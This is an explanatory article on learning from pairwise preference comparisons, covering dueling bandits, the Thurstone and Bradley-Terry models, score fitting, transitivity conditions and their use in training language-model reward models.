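# Learning from pairwise preferences when absolute rewards are not observed

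## Learning from comparisons instead of rewards

Learning from pairwise preferences means using judgments of the form "this one did better than that one" to improve decisions. It is a topic in statistics and machine learning, with roots in psychology. People have used it to rank chess players, tune search engines, train simulated robots and shape the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots. In all these cases, the feedback shows only which of two decisions did better, with no number for how good either one was.

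A single piece of data starts with a situation, such as a question typed into a chatbot, and two options the learner could choose. An option could be an answer, a chess move or a list of search results. Each option leads to an outcome. One answer might fix the user's problem, and the other might waste the user's afternoon. A label called the comparison marks the option with the better outcome. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write this record as a triplet $(x, y^+, y^-)$, where $x$ is the situation, $y^+$ is the option that won and $y^-$ is the option that lost. The learner has to use many such triplets to build a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each option in each situation.

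More familiar kinds of training give the learner more information than comparisons do. In supervised learning, the data contain the correct answer, and the learner can imitate it. Imitating the winner of a comparison is riskier, because the winner may be the less bad of two bad answers. In reinforcement learning, the learner tries an option and receives an absolute reward, a number for that option alone, such as points in a game or revenue from an advertisement. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, in which the learner pulls one arm, sees its reward and learns nothing about the others. *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2011) places its version of preference learning between the bandit and an easier setting in which the learner sees the reward of every option after each choice. This placement slightly overstates how much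 information a comparison gives, because a comparison covers two options where a bandit's reward covers one, but it doesn't show the size of either reward or of the difference between them.

Labels also vary. Ask ten people which of two answers is better, or ask one person on two different days, and the winner may change. The preference probability $P(a \succ b)$ is the chance that option $a$ wins when it meets option $b$, so $P(b \succ a) = 1 - P(a \succ b)$. A table of these chances for every pair of options is a preference matrix. Sui, Zoghi and colleagues, in *Advancements in Dueling Bandits*, give an example with six options, of which the best three have these probabilities of winning:

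| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| **B** | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| **C** | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The learner observes only individual wins and losses, not this table. Because the margins are so small, it needs a large number of comparisons to establish with confidence even that A beats B.

### Ordinal and cardinal information

Ordinal information gives an order without distances. Cardinal information also gives distances, so that a difference of ten is worth twice a difference of five. The distinction comes from economics. As *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards* (2024) recounts, economists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries treated the usefulness of a good as a quantity they could measure and add up. Hicks and Allen objected in 1934 that it has no sensible unit and that consumers only rank goods against each other. The reward in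 ordinary reinforcement learning is cardinal in the earlier economists' sense.

Error-free comparisons of outcomes establish their order, but not how much better one is than another. Suppose a medical treatment can end in result A, B or C, worth 10, 9 and 1 years of good health. Judges who never make mistakes will report that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. They would report the same if B were worth 2 years instead of 9. But the value of B matters to a doctor choosing between a treatment that always ends in B and one that ends in A or C with equal chance. The second treatment is worth 5.5 years on average, so it is the worse choice if B is worth 9 years and the better one if B is worth 2. The doctor cannot determine which is the case from any number of error-free comparisons among A, B and C.

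The order also doesn't determine the overall level of the values. Subtracting 20 from each of the original values gives −10, −11 and −19. All three results now harm the patient, but A still wins both of its comparisons.

Judges' mistakes can be informative. If judges are more likely to disagree about options that lie close together, the frequency of wins holds some information about distance. In the matrix above, A beats C slightly more often than it beats B, which would suggest that C lies further below A than B does. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) distinguishes a purely ordinal comparison, which contains nothing about the size of a difference, from repeated comparisons, which may reveal cardinal information if the chance of winning depends on the gap. That condition is an assumption about the judges, and the labels do not guarantee it.

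### Why collect comparisons at all

In *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that saying which of two actions is better feels much easier than rating each action of an AI system between 0 and 1. The right rating depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done, and the rater often lacks an absolute sense of how good an option is in isolation.

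Christiano also argues that ratings must be sensitive to work, because a system has no incentive to make a small improvement that leaves its rating unchanged. They must also be very consistent from one judgment to the next. These demands conflict, because a rater who gives an answer 0.71 on Monday has to remember that standard on Thursday, when a slightly better answer deserves 0.72. Even ratings that are right on average add noise to training, and direct comparisons avoid some of it. Christiano expects comparisons to help most early in training, when all of a system's outputs are poor. They would all sit near the bottom of an absolute scale, but one is usually better than another.

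Most optimisation methods can also work with comparisons alone, without an absolute score. A programmer testing a change to a system can let the old and new versions compete and keep the winner. In evolutionary search, which breeds better candidates from a population, a candidate's fitness can be its average result against randomly drawn members of the current population.

Much of the case for comparisons rests on introspection about what rating feels like, and laboratory experience has mostly supported it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially when judging the movements of simulated robots. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points to experiments showing that people make different kinds of errors in the two tasks.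 Scores therefore need not contain as much information as direct comparisons, even though any two scores can be turned into a comparison.

Sometimes no usable score exists. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues mention the taste of food and the attractiveness of products, which have no natural scale. The difficulty in chess is different, because a game involves some 80 to 100 decisions and even professionals struggle to put a number on a given position, while a beginner can see who won. Demonstrations, the other obvious source of training data, are also limited. Christiano and colleagues point to robots with many joints and bodies quite unlike a human's, which a person may be unable to steer through a task but can still watch and judge.

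Sometimes comparisons can be collected without asking anyone for them. Search engines record what their users click, but a click is an imperfect vote for a page because it also depends on the page's position in the results. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) studied this effect in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. They gave students at Cornell University ten questions to answer with Google while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. In a second round, the researchers secretly reversed the order of the results for some students. The average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, so the students did notice that the top results had become worse. If position had played no part, reversing a list of ten would have moved the average to about 8.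 Only five students with usable recordings saw reversed lists, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the effect of position is clear. The researchers also found that clicks depend on the quality of the surrounding results, so a mediocre page can attract clicks when the pages around it are poor.

A click is therefore a poor absolute score, but it is more useful as a comparison. Before students clicked the third result, they had looked at the second in 82.6% of cases and at the first in 73.9%. They had usually seen the higher results and skipped them despite the tendency to click top results, which is good evidence that they preferred the third. Shivaswamy and Joachims apply the same logic to a whole list. If the engine shows pages A, B, C, D and E in that order and the user clicks C and D, the user would presumably have preferred the order C, D, A, B, E. Likewise, a customer who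 ignores a recommended film and rents another has compared the two, though how much the customer enjoyed either remains unknown.

Yue and Joachims (2009) observe in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* that there is no clear way to establish reliably that a list of search results has a value of, say, 5.6 to its reader. But an experimenter can find out which of two search engines' lists has the higher value by mixing them into one list and seeing which engine's results get more clicks.

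### From psychology to language models

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published "A Law of Comparative Judgment", which proposed using many judgments about pairs to measure things for which no instrument exists, such as how heavy an object feels or how extreme an opinion sounds. Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used a similar idea to rank chess players. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that still dominates the field, in which every option has a hidden score and the difference between two scores sets the chance that one beats the other. All four were mainly interested in measurement, which meant finding the scale behind comparisons that had already been collected.

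Machine learning extended the use of comparisons from measurement to decision-making. In 2009 Yue and Joachims named the dueling bandits problem, in which the learner repeatedly picks two options to compare and is penalized for showing people bad ones. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) belongs to a line of work that replaces the table of pairs with an underlying utility, in order to handle very large or even infinite sets of options. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons to deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks to act over many steps. With 900 comparisons of short video clips, made in less than an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward to write down. Comparisons were then used to train language models. The standard method collects judgments of which of two answers is better, trains a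 reward model to predict the scores behind those judgments, and then adjusts the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

### From labels to a good decision

A learner can safely act on comparisons only if the options have hidden scores, the comparisons determine those scores, and the highest-scoring option is the best one.

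Pukdee and colleagues note that the standard analyses assume scores exist, although labels now come from human annotators and AI systems that may not judge by scores. A small change to the matrix above breaks this assumption. Sui and colleagues keep A ahead of B and B ahead of C, each with probability 0.53, but let C beat A with probability 0.52. If a higher score means winning more often than not, A's score must exceed B's, B's must exceed C's, and C's must exceed A's, which is impossible.

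Where scores do exist, the comparisons determine them only up to a constant. Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the predicted labels stay the same. The learner can therefore find out that A is the best available option, but not whether A is good. If no option from one group has ever been compared with an option from another, all the scores in one group can also shift by the same amount relative to the other group's without contradicting any label.

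Scores that fit the labels may still favour the wrong choice. In a simple example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), two language models answer the same three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one of them, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, so a developer who counts wins will release B. The problem would disappear if the developer could take the better answer to every prompt, but training often improves some answers at the expense of others. The developer then has to know how much a win on one prompt is worth compared with losses elsewhere. Christiano was content to do without that knowledge for most uses because he expected training on wins and losses alone to settle on behaviour that no alternative reliably beats, though by that standard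 B is the better model here.

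## How comparisons are turned into scores

Turning win rates into distances between options requires an assumption about how judges make mistakes. The usual one is that a judge perceives each option's hidden score with random error.

### From noisy impressions to win probabilities

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* explains why a judge who compares the same two samples of handwriting more than once may reverse their preference. The impression each sample makes fluctuates around a usual level, and the judge prefers whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment.

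In symbols, option $i$ has a score $s_i$ and makes the impression $s_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. It beats option $j$ when $s_i + \varepsilon_i > s_j + \varepsilon_j$, which is the same as $\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i < s_i - s_j$. The preference probability therefore depends only on the gap between the scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = F(s_i - s_j)$$

Here $F(d)$, called the link function, is the chance that the difference in noise falls below $d$. It equals one half when the gap is zero and rises towards 1 as the gap grows.

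Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution. In Case V, the simplest of the paper's five versions, the noise is independent and has the same standard deviation for every option. If that standard deviation is 1, the difference between two noises has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and $P(i \succ j) = \Phi((s_i - s_j)/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The noise may not be independent, because a judge in a generous mood may think better of both samples, and a very fine sample may make the one beside it look worse. Thurstone thought it safe to ignore both effects for complicated material such as handwriting, but not for lifted weights or shades of grey.

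The Bradley-Terry model follows from the same argument, but with noise from the Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts a 1967 explanation for the two choices of noise. Suppose many small stimuli make up an impression. If the judge responds to their average, the noise is normal and Thurstone's model results. If the judge responds to the strongest, the noise is typically Gumbel.

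To derive the formula, write $w_i = e^{s_i}$ and call it the option's worth. With Gumbel noise, the chance that option $j$'s impression falls below $x$ is $\exp(-w_j e^{-x})$, leaving out a constant that affects all options alike. Option $i$ wins if its impression lands at some $x$ and option $j$'s lands below it. Adding up over all values of $x$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w_i e^{-x} \exp\left(-(w_i + w_j)e^{-x}\right) dx = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

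Dividing top and bottom by $w_i$ turns this into the logistic function of the score gap, which most authors write as $\sigma$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The version with worths works like drawing marbles from a bag. Two children put their marbles into one bag and draw one at random, and the child who owns it wins. A child with three marbles beats a child with one 75% of the time.

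In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that item $i$ beats item $j$ are the ratio of their scores, $w_i / w_j$, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, each has odds of 3 to 1. The odds that A beats C are then 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. In Thurstone's model, the gaps between scores add, and the normal curve converts them to win rates. A 75% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.6745 standard deviations, so the gap between A and C is 1.349, which gives A a 91% chance of beating C.

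Even if the other two probabilities were known exactly, it would take about 2,800 comparisons of A with C for the difference between the models' predictions, 90% and 91%, to reach two standard errors. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) accordingly reports that the two models give very similar results in practice. Their predictions differ proportionally more when preferences are stronger. If A beats B and B beats C 95% of the time instead of 75%, C should beat A about once in 360 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and once in 2,000 under Thurstone.

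Bradley-Terry is popular in large part because it is convenient, but there are also principled arguments for it. Hamilton and colleagues show that the model follows from assuming that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. It also follows from assuming that, for a given schedule of comparisons, the options' win totals contain all the information about their scores.

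The model extends to rankings of several options. In the Plackett-Luce model, a judge picks the best option with probability proportional to its worth, removes it, and repeats the choice among the rest. For three options, the chance of the order $i$, $j$, $k$ is

$$\frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j + w_k} \times \frac{w_j}{w_j + w_k}$$

In the chain above, A, B and C have worths of 9, 3 and 1, so a judge should rank them in that order with probability $\frac{9}{13} \times \frac{3}{4}$, or 52%. The extension adds the assumption that the relative odds of two options stay the same whatever other options are available. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) proved that several noise distributions give exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities for pairs, but only the Gumbel distribution also gives the extension's probabilities when judges choose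 among three options.

### Fitting the scores

The standard way to find the scores is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed results most probable. Equivalently, the learner minimises a loss that adds up over comparisons. If $s^+$ is the winner's score and $s^-$ the loser's, one comparison contributes

$$\ell = -\ln \sigma(s^+ - s^-)$$

In language-model training, a neural network $r$ scores each answer given the prompt $x$, so the loss becomes $-\ln \sigma(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert notes that almost everyone in practice reduces judgments to a chosen and a rejected answer and trains with this loss.

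Let $p = \sigma(s^+ - s^-)$ be the probability that the current scores gave to the actual winner. The gradient is simple:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s^+} = -(1 - p), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s^-} = 1 - p$$

Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by an amount proportional to $1 - p$, where $p is the probability the scores gave to that result. Suppose the scores give A a 90% chance against C. If A wins, the step is proportional to 0.1. If C wins, the step is proportional to 0.9 and goes the other way. Nine expected wins roughly cancel one upset, so the scores settle when upsets happen about as often as predicted. Elo ratings in chess use nearly the same update after each game. A drawback is that a careless label can also cause a large step, and the step is largest when the answers differ most in quality.

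Suppose A and B meet 40 times and A wins 30. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that A beats B. The wins push the gap between their scores up with a total force of $30(1 - p)$, and the losses push it down with a total force of $10p$. These balance at $p = 0.75$, where the gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

If A wins all 40 comparisons, the best estimate of the gap is infinite, because every increase improves the fit. A gap of 3 gives this record a probability of 14%, a gap of 5 gives it 76%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.8%. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, states the general condition for a finite and unique estimate: however the options are divided into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten an option in the other.

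Language-model data usually fail this condition badly, because most pairs of answers get only one label, so the preferred answer wins every comparison in its pair. The scores stay finite mainly because the network scores many similar answers with the same parameters, and because developers stop training early or penalise large scores. The size of the gap between two fitted scores therefore partly reflects those choices.

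For a modest number of options no gradient is necessary. Hunter describes a method that goes back to Zermelo. It starts with arbitrary worths and repeatedly replaces each one by

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} N_{ij}/(w_i + w_j)}$$

where $W_i$ is option $i$'s total number of wins and $N_{ij}$ is the number of times it met $j$. When the numbers stop changing, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Bradley applies the method to a taste test of four versions of a product and finds that about ten rounds are enough for four decimal places. The fitted worths, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143.

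| Comparison | Meetings | Actual wins | Fitted wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 over version 1 | 140 | 112 | 115.9 |
| Version 3 over version 1 | 54 | 39 | 36.7 |
| Version 4 over version 1 | 57 | 34 | 32.5 |
| Version 2 over version 3 | 63 | 46 | 43.7 |
| Version 2 over version 4 | 58 | 47 | 45.5 |
| Version 3 over version 4 | 0 | – | – |

Nobody tasted versions 3 and 4 against each other, but their worths imply that version 3 would win 62% of the time. Such predictions are a large part of the reason for using scores. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) points out that a model with a separate probability for every pair and no assumption of transitivity gives no basis for saying anything about options that were never compared with each other. Scores also take far fewer numbers, since a hundred options form 4,950 pairs but 99 score differences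 determine all of their probabilities.

The prediction relies on the model, which Bradley checks by comparing the last two columns. If the model were true, a mismatch at least this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time, so the comparison gives no reason to reject it. But the check isn't very strict, because the model has three free scores to fit only five observed win rates.

### The missing zero and the borrowed unit

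If every comparison is between answers in the same situation, a different constant can be added to the scores in each situation without changing how well they fit the comparisons. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to an arithmetic question at 6 and 5, and two answers to a medical question at 2 and −1. Subtracting 10 from both arithmetic scores leaves the gap between them at 1, so every predicted label and the total loss stay the same. However, the worse arithmetic answer now scores −5, which is below the better medical answer instead of above it, so the labels don't determine which of those two answers is better.

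The reward model will still output numbers, whose levels come from its starting parameters and from whatever it generalises across questions. These levels don't affect a choice between answers to the same question, but they would mislead a developer who averaged the scores by topic to find where a chatbot performs worst. Statisticians fix the free constant by convention. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, make the scores sum to zero, and Thurstone set one specimen's score to zero.

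The unit of the scores comes from the noise. Doubling all scores and the spread of the noise leaves every preference probability unchanged, so Thurstone used the spread as the unit of measurement. A win rate of 75% corresponds to a gap of 1.10 in the Bradley-Terry model and 0.95 in Thurstone's Case V. A change of unit alone would be harmless, like switching from miles to kilometres, but changing the link function also changes the gaps relative to one another. The table below sets the gap for a 75% win rate to 1 and adds a third link, a straight line, which results if the difference in noise is equally likely to take any value within a fixed range.

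| Win rate | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 | 1.96 |

These differences can change a decision. In the example of the doctor with three possible results, suppose A now beats B in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in 99%. The doctor can choose a safe treatment that always leads to B, or a risky one that leads to A with 80% probability and to C otherwise. The risky treatment is better on average if the gap between B and C is less than four times the gap between A and B. It is 4.18 times as large under Bradley-Terry, so the doctor should choose the safe treatment, but only 3.45 times as large under Thurstone, so the doctor should choose the risky one. Comparing A with C directly would hardly help show which model is right, because both predict that A wins more than 99.6%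 of the time.

Thurstone called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and suggested a way to test the normal curve. If the curve is right, the options should have the same positions on the scale whichever of them serves as the point of comparison, and other curves should produce inconsistencies. Thurstone thought a clear result would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement. Without one, he made the normal curve part of the definition of the scale. People who build reward models today do the same with the logistic curve, usually without saying so.

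### When scores can represent the data

Bradley-Terry scores exist only if the odds really do multiply. For any three options, going round the circle in one direction must be as probable as going round it in the other:

$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(A \succ C)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)$$

The small matrix in the previous section fails this test, even though it looks orderly. A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.53, so A should beat C with probability 0.56, but the matrix has 0.54. A different link function could still fit these three options if it rose steeply near zero and then flattened.

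Some tables of preference probabilities cannot be fit by any link function, because every link function requires an option with a higher score to do at least as well against every opponent. This requirement is called strong stochastic transitivity: the options have an order such that, if $i$ stands above $j$, then $P(i \succ k) \geq P(j \succ k)$ for every $k$. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's chance of beating C must be at least the larger of those two chances. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires only that it be at least the smaller of the two, and weak stochastic transitivity only that it be at least one half. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) orders the models by strictness: Bradley-Terry and Thurstone are link-function models, and all link-function models fall within the strong class, which is inside the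 moderate class, which is inside the weak class.

Strong transitivity is necessary for scores but not sufficient, as Shah and colleagues show with four cars. Cars 1 to 4 travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel, and are numbered from most to least comfortable. Buyers take the more economical car if it goes at least 10 kilometres further per litre, and otherwise choose by comfort, with some noise. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8. If scores existed, the gap between cars 1 and 2 would therefore have to exceed the gap between cars 3 and 4. Rearranging $s_1 - s_2 > s_3 - s_4$ gives $s_1 - s_3 > s_2 - s_4$, so car 1 would have to do at least as well against car 3 as car 2 does against car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 on comfort with probability only 7/8, while car 2 always beats car 4 on fuel. No four scores can therefore reproduce these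 probabilities under any link, even though the cars have a consistent order.

Researchers disagree about how often this matters in practice. Bradley reports that the model usually fits data from food technology and consumer testing. When it fails, one or more products often have a characteristic that the others lack. Shah and colleagues cite experiments whose results contradict the standard curves, including a 1997 study by Ballinger and Wilcox in which strong stochastic transitivity usually held. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because four versions of one food probably differ mainly in one respect, and small taste tests can miss moderate violations. Chatbot answers seem more like the cars, since Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things that a reward model compresses into one number.

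*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) describes the restriction in terms of matrices. A single list of scores forces the table of score gaps to have rank 2. Newer models allow a higher rank and can represent cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which some real data contain.

### What a fit recovers

Pukdee and colleagues ask which ways of producing the triplets $(x, y^+, y^-)$ lead to a Bradley-Terry model. They prove that it is enough for winners $y^+$ and losers $y^-$ to come from two separate sources that draw independently in each situation $x$, even if nobody involved has a hidden score in mind.

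Suppose, for a given prompt, a strong chatbot supplies the winners and a weak one the losers. The strong chatbot gives answer $a$ 60% of the time, $b$ 30% and $c$ 10%. The weak one gives them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. A record in which $a$ beats $b$ has probability $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$, and one in which $b$ beats $a$ has probability $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. Among records with both answers, $a$ wins 75% of the time. The same arithmetic works for every pair and gives each answer the score

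$$r(x, y) = \ln \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities with which the two sources produce the answer. Here the worths are 3, 1 and 0.2.

Under this formula, such a score measures how much more typical an answer is of the winning source than of the losing one. If the strong chatbot also writes longer answers, length will raise the score, even though no judge has ever preferred longer answers.

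The theorem has a partial converse. Any set of preference probabilities that fits the Bradley-Terry model could have come from two independent sources, though the actual data may not have. Independence is therefore worth checking, but a dataset without it can still fit the model. Pukdee and colleagues warn in particular about winning answers made by editing the losing ones, since each winner then depends heavily on the loser.

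Training on data that do not fit the model still produces scores. Let $p_{ij}$ be the true preference probability for a pair and $n_{ij}$ the number of times the pair appears. Apart from a constant, the expected loss equals

$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij} \left[ p_{ij} \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} + (1 - p_{ij}) \ln \frac{1 - p_{ij}}{1 - q_{ij}} \right], \qquad q_{ij} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

The bracket is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the model's probability matches the true one. Fitting therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the truth, weighting each pair by how often it was compared. Pukdee and colleagues prove this result for triplets from any source and for scores that depend on the situation. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models and Multiclass Probability Estimates* (Huang, Weng and Lin, 2006)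 describes a method from 1998 that minimises the same weighted distance to combine the outputs of pairwise classifiers.

The weights can matter a good deal. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each exactly 75% of the time. No Bradley-Terry model fits, because A should beat C 90% of the time. With unlimited data, the fitted probabilities depend on how often A meets C:

| How often A meets C, relative to each other pair | A over B | B over C | A over C |
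|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as often | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Equally often | 68% | 68% | 82% |
| Ten times as often | 64% | 64% | 76% |

The judges are the same in every row, and only the experimenter's choice of pairs differs. That choice nearly halves the gap between A and C, from 2.05 to 1.16. It can even change the winner if the preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Comparing A with B ten times as often as the other pairs gives A the highest score, while comparing B with C ten times as often gives B the highest score.

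Pukdee and colleagues also checked the projection in a simulation with 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, without changing the closest Bradley-Terry model, and trained small neural networks on both versions. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about equally close to the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original probabilities and 6.6 for the altered ones. More comparisons reduce the sampling error, but not the distance between the true probabilities and the nearest Bradley-Terry model.

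## When one candidate succeeds and another fails

Some comparisons can be settled without a judge, such as when two programs run against the same tests and only one passes, or when two robots try to put a mug in a microwave and only one succeeds. The logistic curve then follows from the candidates' chances of success, so it doesn't depend on a guess about how judges make mistakes.

### Log-odds of success as scores

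Suppose candidate A succeeds at a task with probability $p$ and candidate B with probability $q$, and neither attempt affects the other. A pair of attempts can end in four ways:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | $pq$ | $p(1-q)$ |
| **A fails** | $(1-p)q$ | $(1-p)(1-q)$ |

A pair in which exactly one attempt succeeds is a discordant pair. The other pairs are ties and don't show which candidate is better. A's share of the wins among discordant pairs is

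$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + q(1-p)}$$

Dividing top and bottom by $(1-p)(1-q)$ turns each success rate into odds:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\frac{p}{1-p}}{\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{q}{1-q}} = \sigma\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, where a candidate's worth is its odds of success and its score is the logarithm of those odds. The result is a special case of the theorem by Pukdee and colleagues on independent winners and losers.

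If A succeeds 80% of the time and B 50%, A alone succeeds in $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$ of pairs and B alone in $0.5 \times 0.2 = 10\%$, so A wins 80% of the discordant pairs. If B succeeds only 20% of the time, the figures are 64% and 4%, and A wins 94% of the discordant pairs. In the first case, A's share of wins equals its own success rate. This happens whenever the opponent succeeds half the time, because the opponent's odds of success are then 1. A developer with one candidate known to succeed 50% of the time can therefore work out other candidates' absolute success rates by comparing them with it.

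Hamilton and colleagues derive the same formula from a sudden-death contest, in which two teams play rounds until one succeeds where the other fails. They also consider a contest that ends when one team is $r$ successes ahead, where the odds of winning are the sudden-death odds raised to the power $r$. With success rates of 80% and 50% and a required lead of two, A's odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and A wins 94% of contests. The gap between the scores doubles although neither candidate has changed, so scores from contests with different rules are not on the same scale.

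### What disappears with the ties

Many datasets store only a winner and a loser and leave out ties. The three pairs of candidates below would look alike in such a dataset.

| Success rates of A and B | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both succeed | Both fail | A's share of discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 98% | 1.98% | 0.98% | 97.02% | 0.02% | 67% |
| 2% and 1% | 1.98% | 0.98% | 0.02% | 97.02% | 67% |
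| 60% and 43% | 34.2% | 17.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 67% |

A developer might happily release either candidate in the first row and neither in the second. Counting the ties separates the third row from the others, since 51% of its pairs are discordant instead of 3%. But it doesn't separate the first row from the second. Write $a$ and $b$ for the shares of all pairs in which only A or only B succeeds. Their difference gives the difference in success rates, $a - b = p - q$. Substituting this into $a = p(1-q)$ gives

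$$p^2 - (1 + a - b)\,p + a = 0$$

With $a = 0.0198$ and $b = 0.0098$, the two solutions are $p = 0.99$ and $p = 0.02$. To choose between them, the developer has to know whether most ties were joint successes or joint failures.

Dropping the ties does no harm when deciding which candidate is better, because a tie adds equally to both candidates' successes or to both candidates' failures. Statisticians have dropped ties deliberately since 1947, when Quinn McNemar published a test for paired yes-or-no results that uses only the two counts of pairs in which the results differ. But the ties do matter when deciding whether the better candidate is good enough to use, and whether the difference between the two is one percentage point or seventeen.

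### Shared difficulty cancels

So far each candidate has had a single success rate, but real tasks differ in difficulty. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for analysing tests, gives each candidate $i$ an ability $\lambda_i$ and each task $v$ a difficulty $\delta_v$. The odds of success are $e^{\lambda_i - \delta_v}$. When two candidates attempt the same task, Hamilton and colleagues show that the difficulty cancels:

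$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\lambda_i - \delta_v}}{e^{\lambda_i - \delta_v} + e^{\lambda_j - \delta_v}} = \frac{e^{\lambda_i}}{e^{\lambda_i} + e^{\lambda_j}}$$

In the following example, A's odds are always four times B's.

| Task | A succeeds | B succeeds | Discordant pairs | A's share of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94% | 80% | 24% | 80% |
| Medium | 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Hard | 20% | 6% | 24% | 80% |

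If A had attempted only hard tasks and B only easy ones, A would succeed 20% of the time and B 80%, so B would wrongly look far better. Pairing the attempts by task removes this error, and the developer can pool discordant pairs from all three kinds of task without knowing which tasks were hard. However, the formula holds for each task separately, not for success rates averaged over tasks. Over an equal mix of easy and hard tasks, A succeeds 57% of the time and B 43%. With those averages, the formula predicts that A wins 64% of discordant pairs, but A actually wins 80%.

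Estimating every task's difficulty along with the abilities doubles the estimated gap between two candidates who each attempt every task once. For a discordant pair, the best-fitting difficulty lies halfway between the two abilities, so the fitted chance that A succeeds is $\sigma((\lambda_A - \lambda_B)/2)$. If A wins 80% of discordant pairs, matching that figure requires a gap of $2 \ln 4$ instead of $\ln 4$, which makes the fitted odds ratio between the candidates 16 instead of 4. Adding tasks doesn't help, because each new task adds another difficulty to estimate.

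Yang and Ma (2024), in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, avoid this problem in the setting Rasch designed the model for, estimating how hard test questions are when the test-takers' abilities are unknown. Their method randomly splits each person's answers into pairs, keeps the pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to them. The person's ability cancels just as the task's difficulty does above. Each answer enters only one pair, which keeps the comparisons independent.

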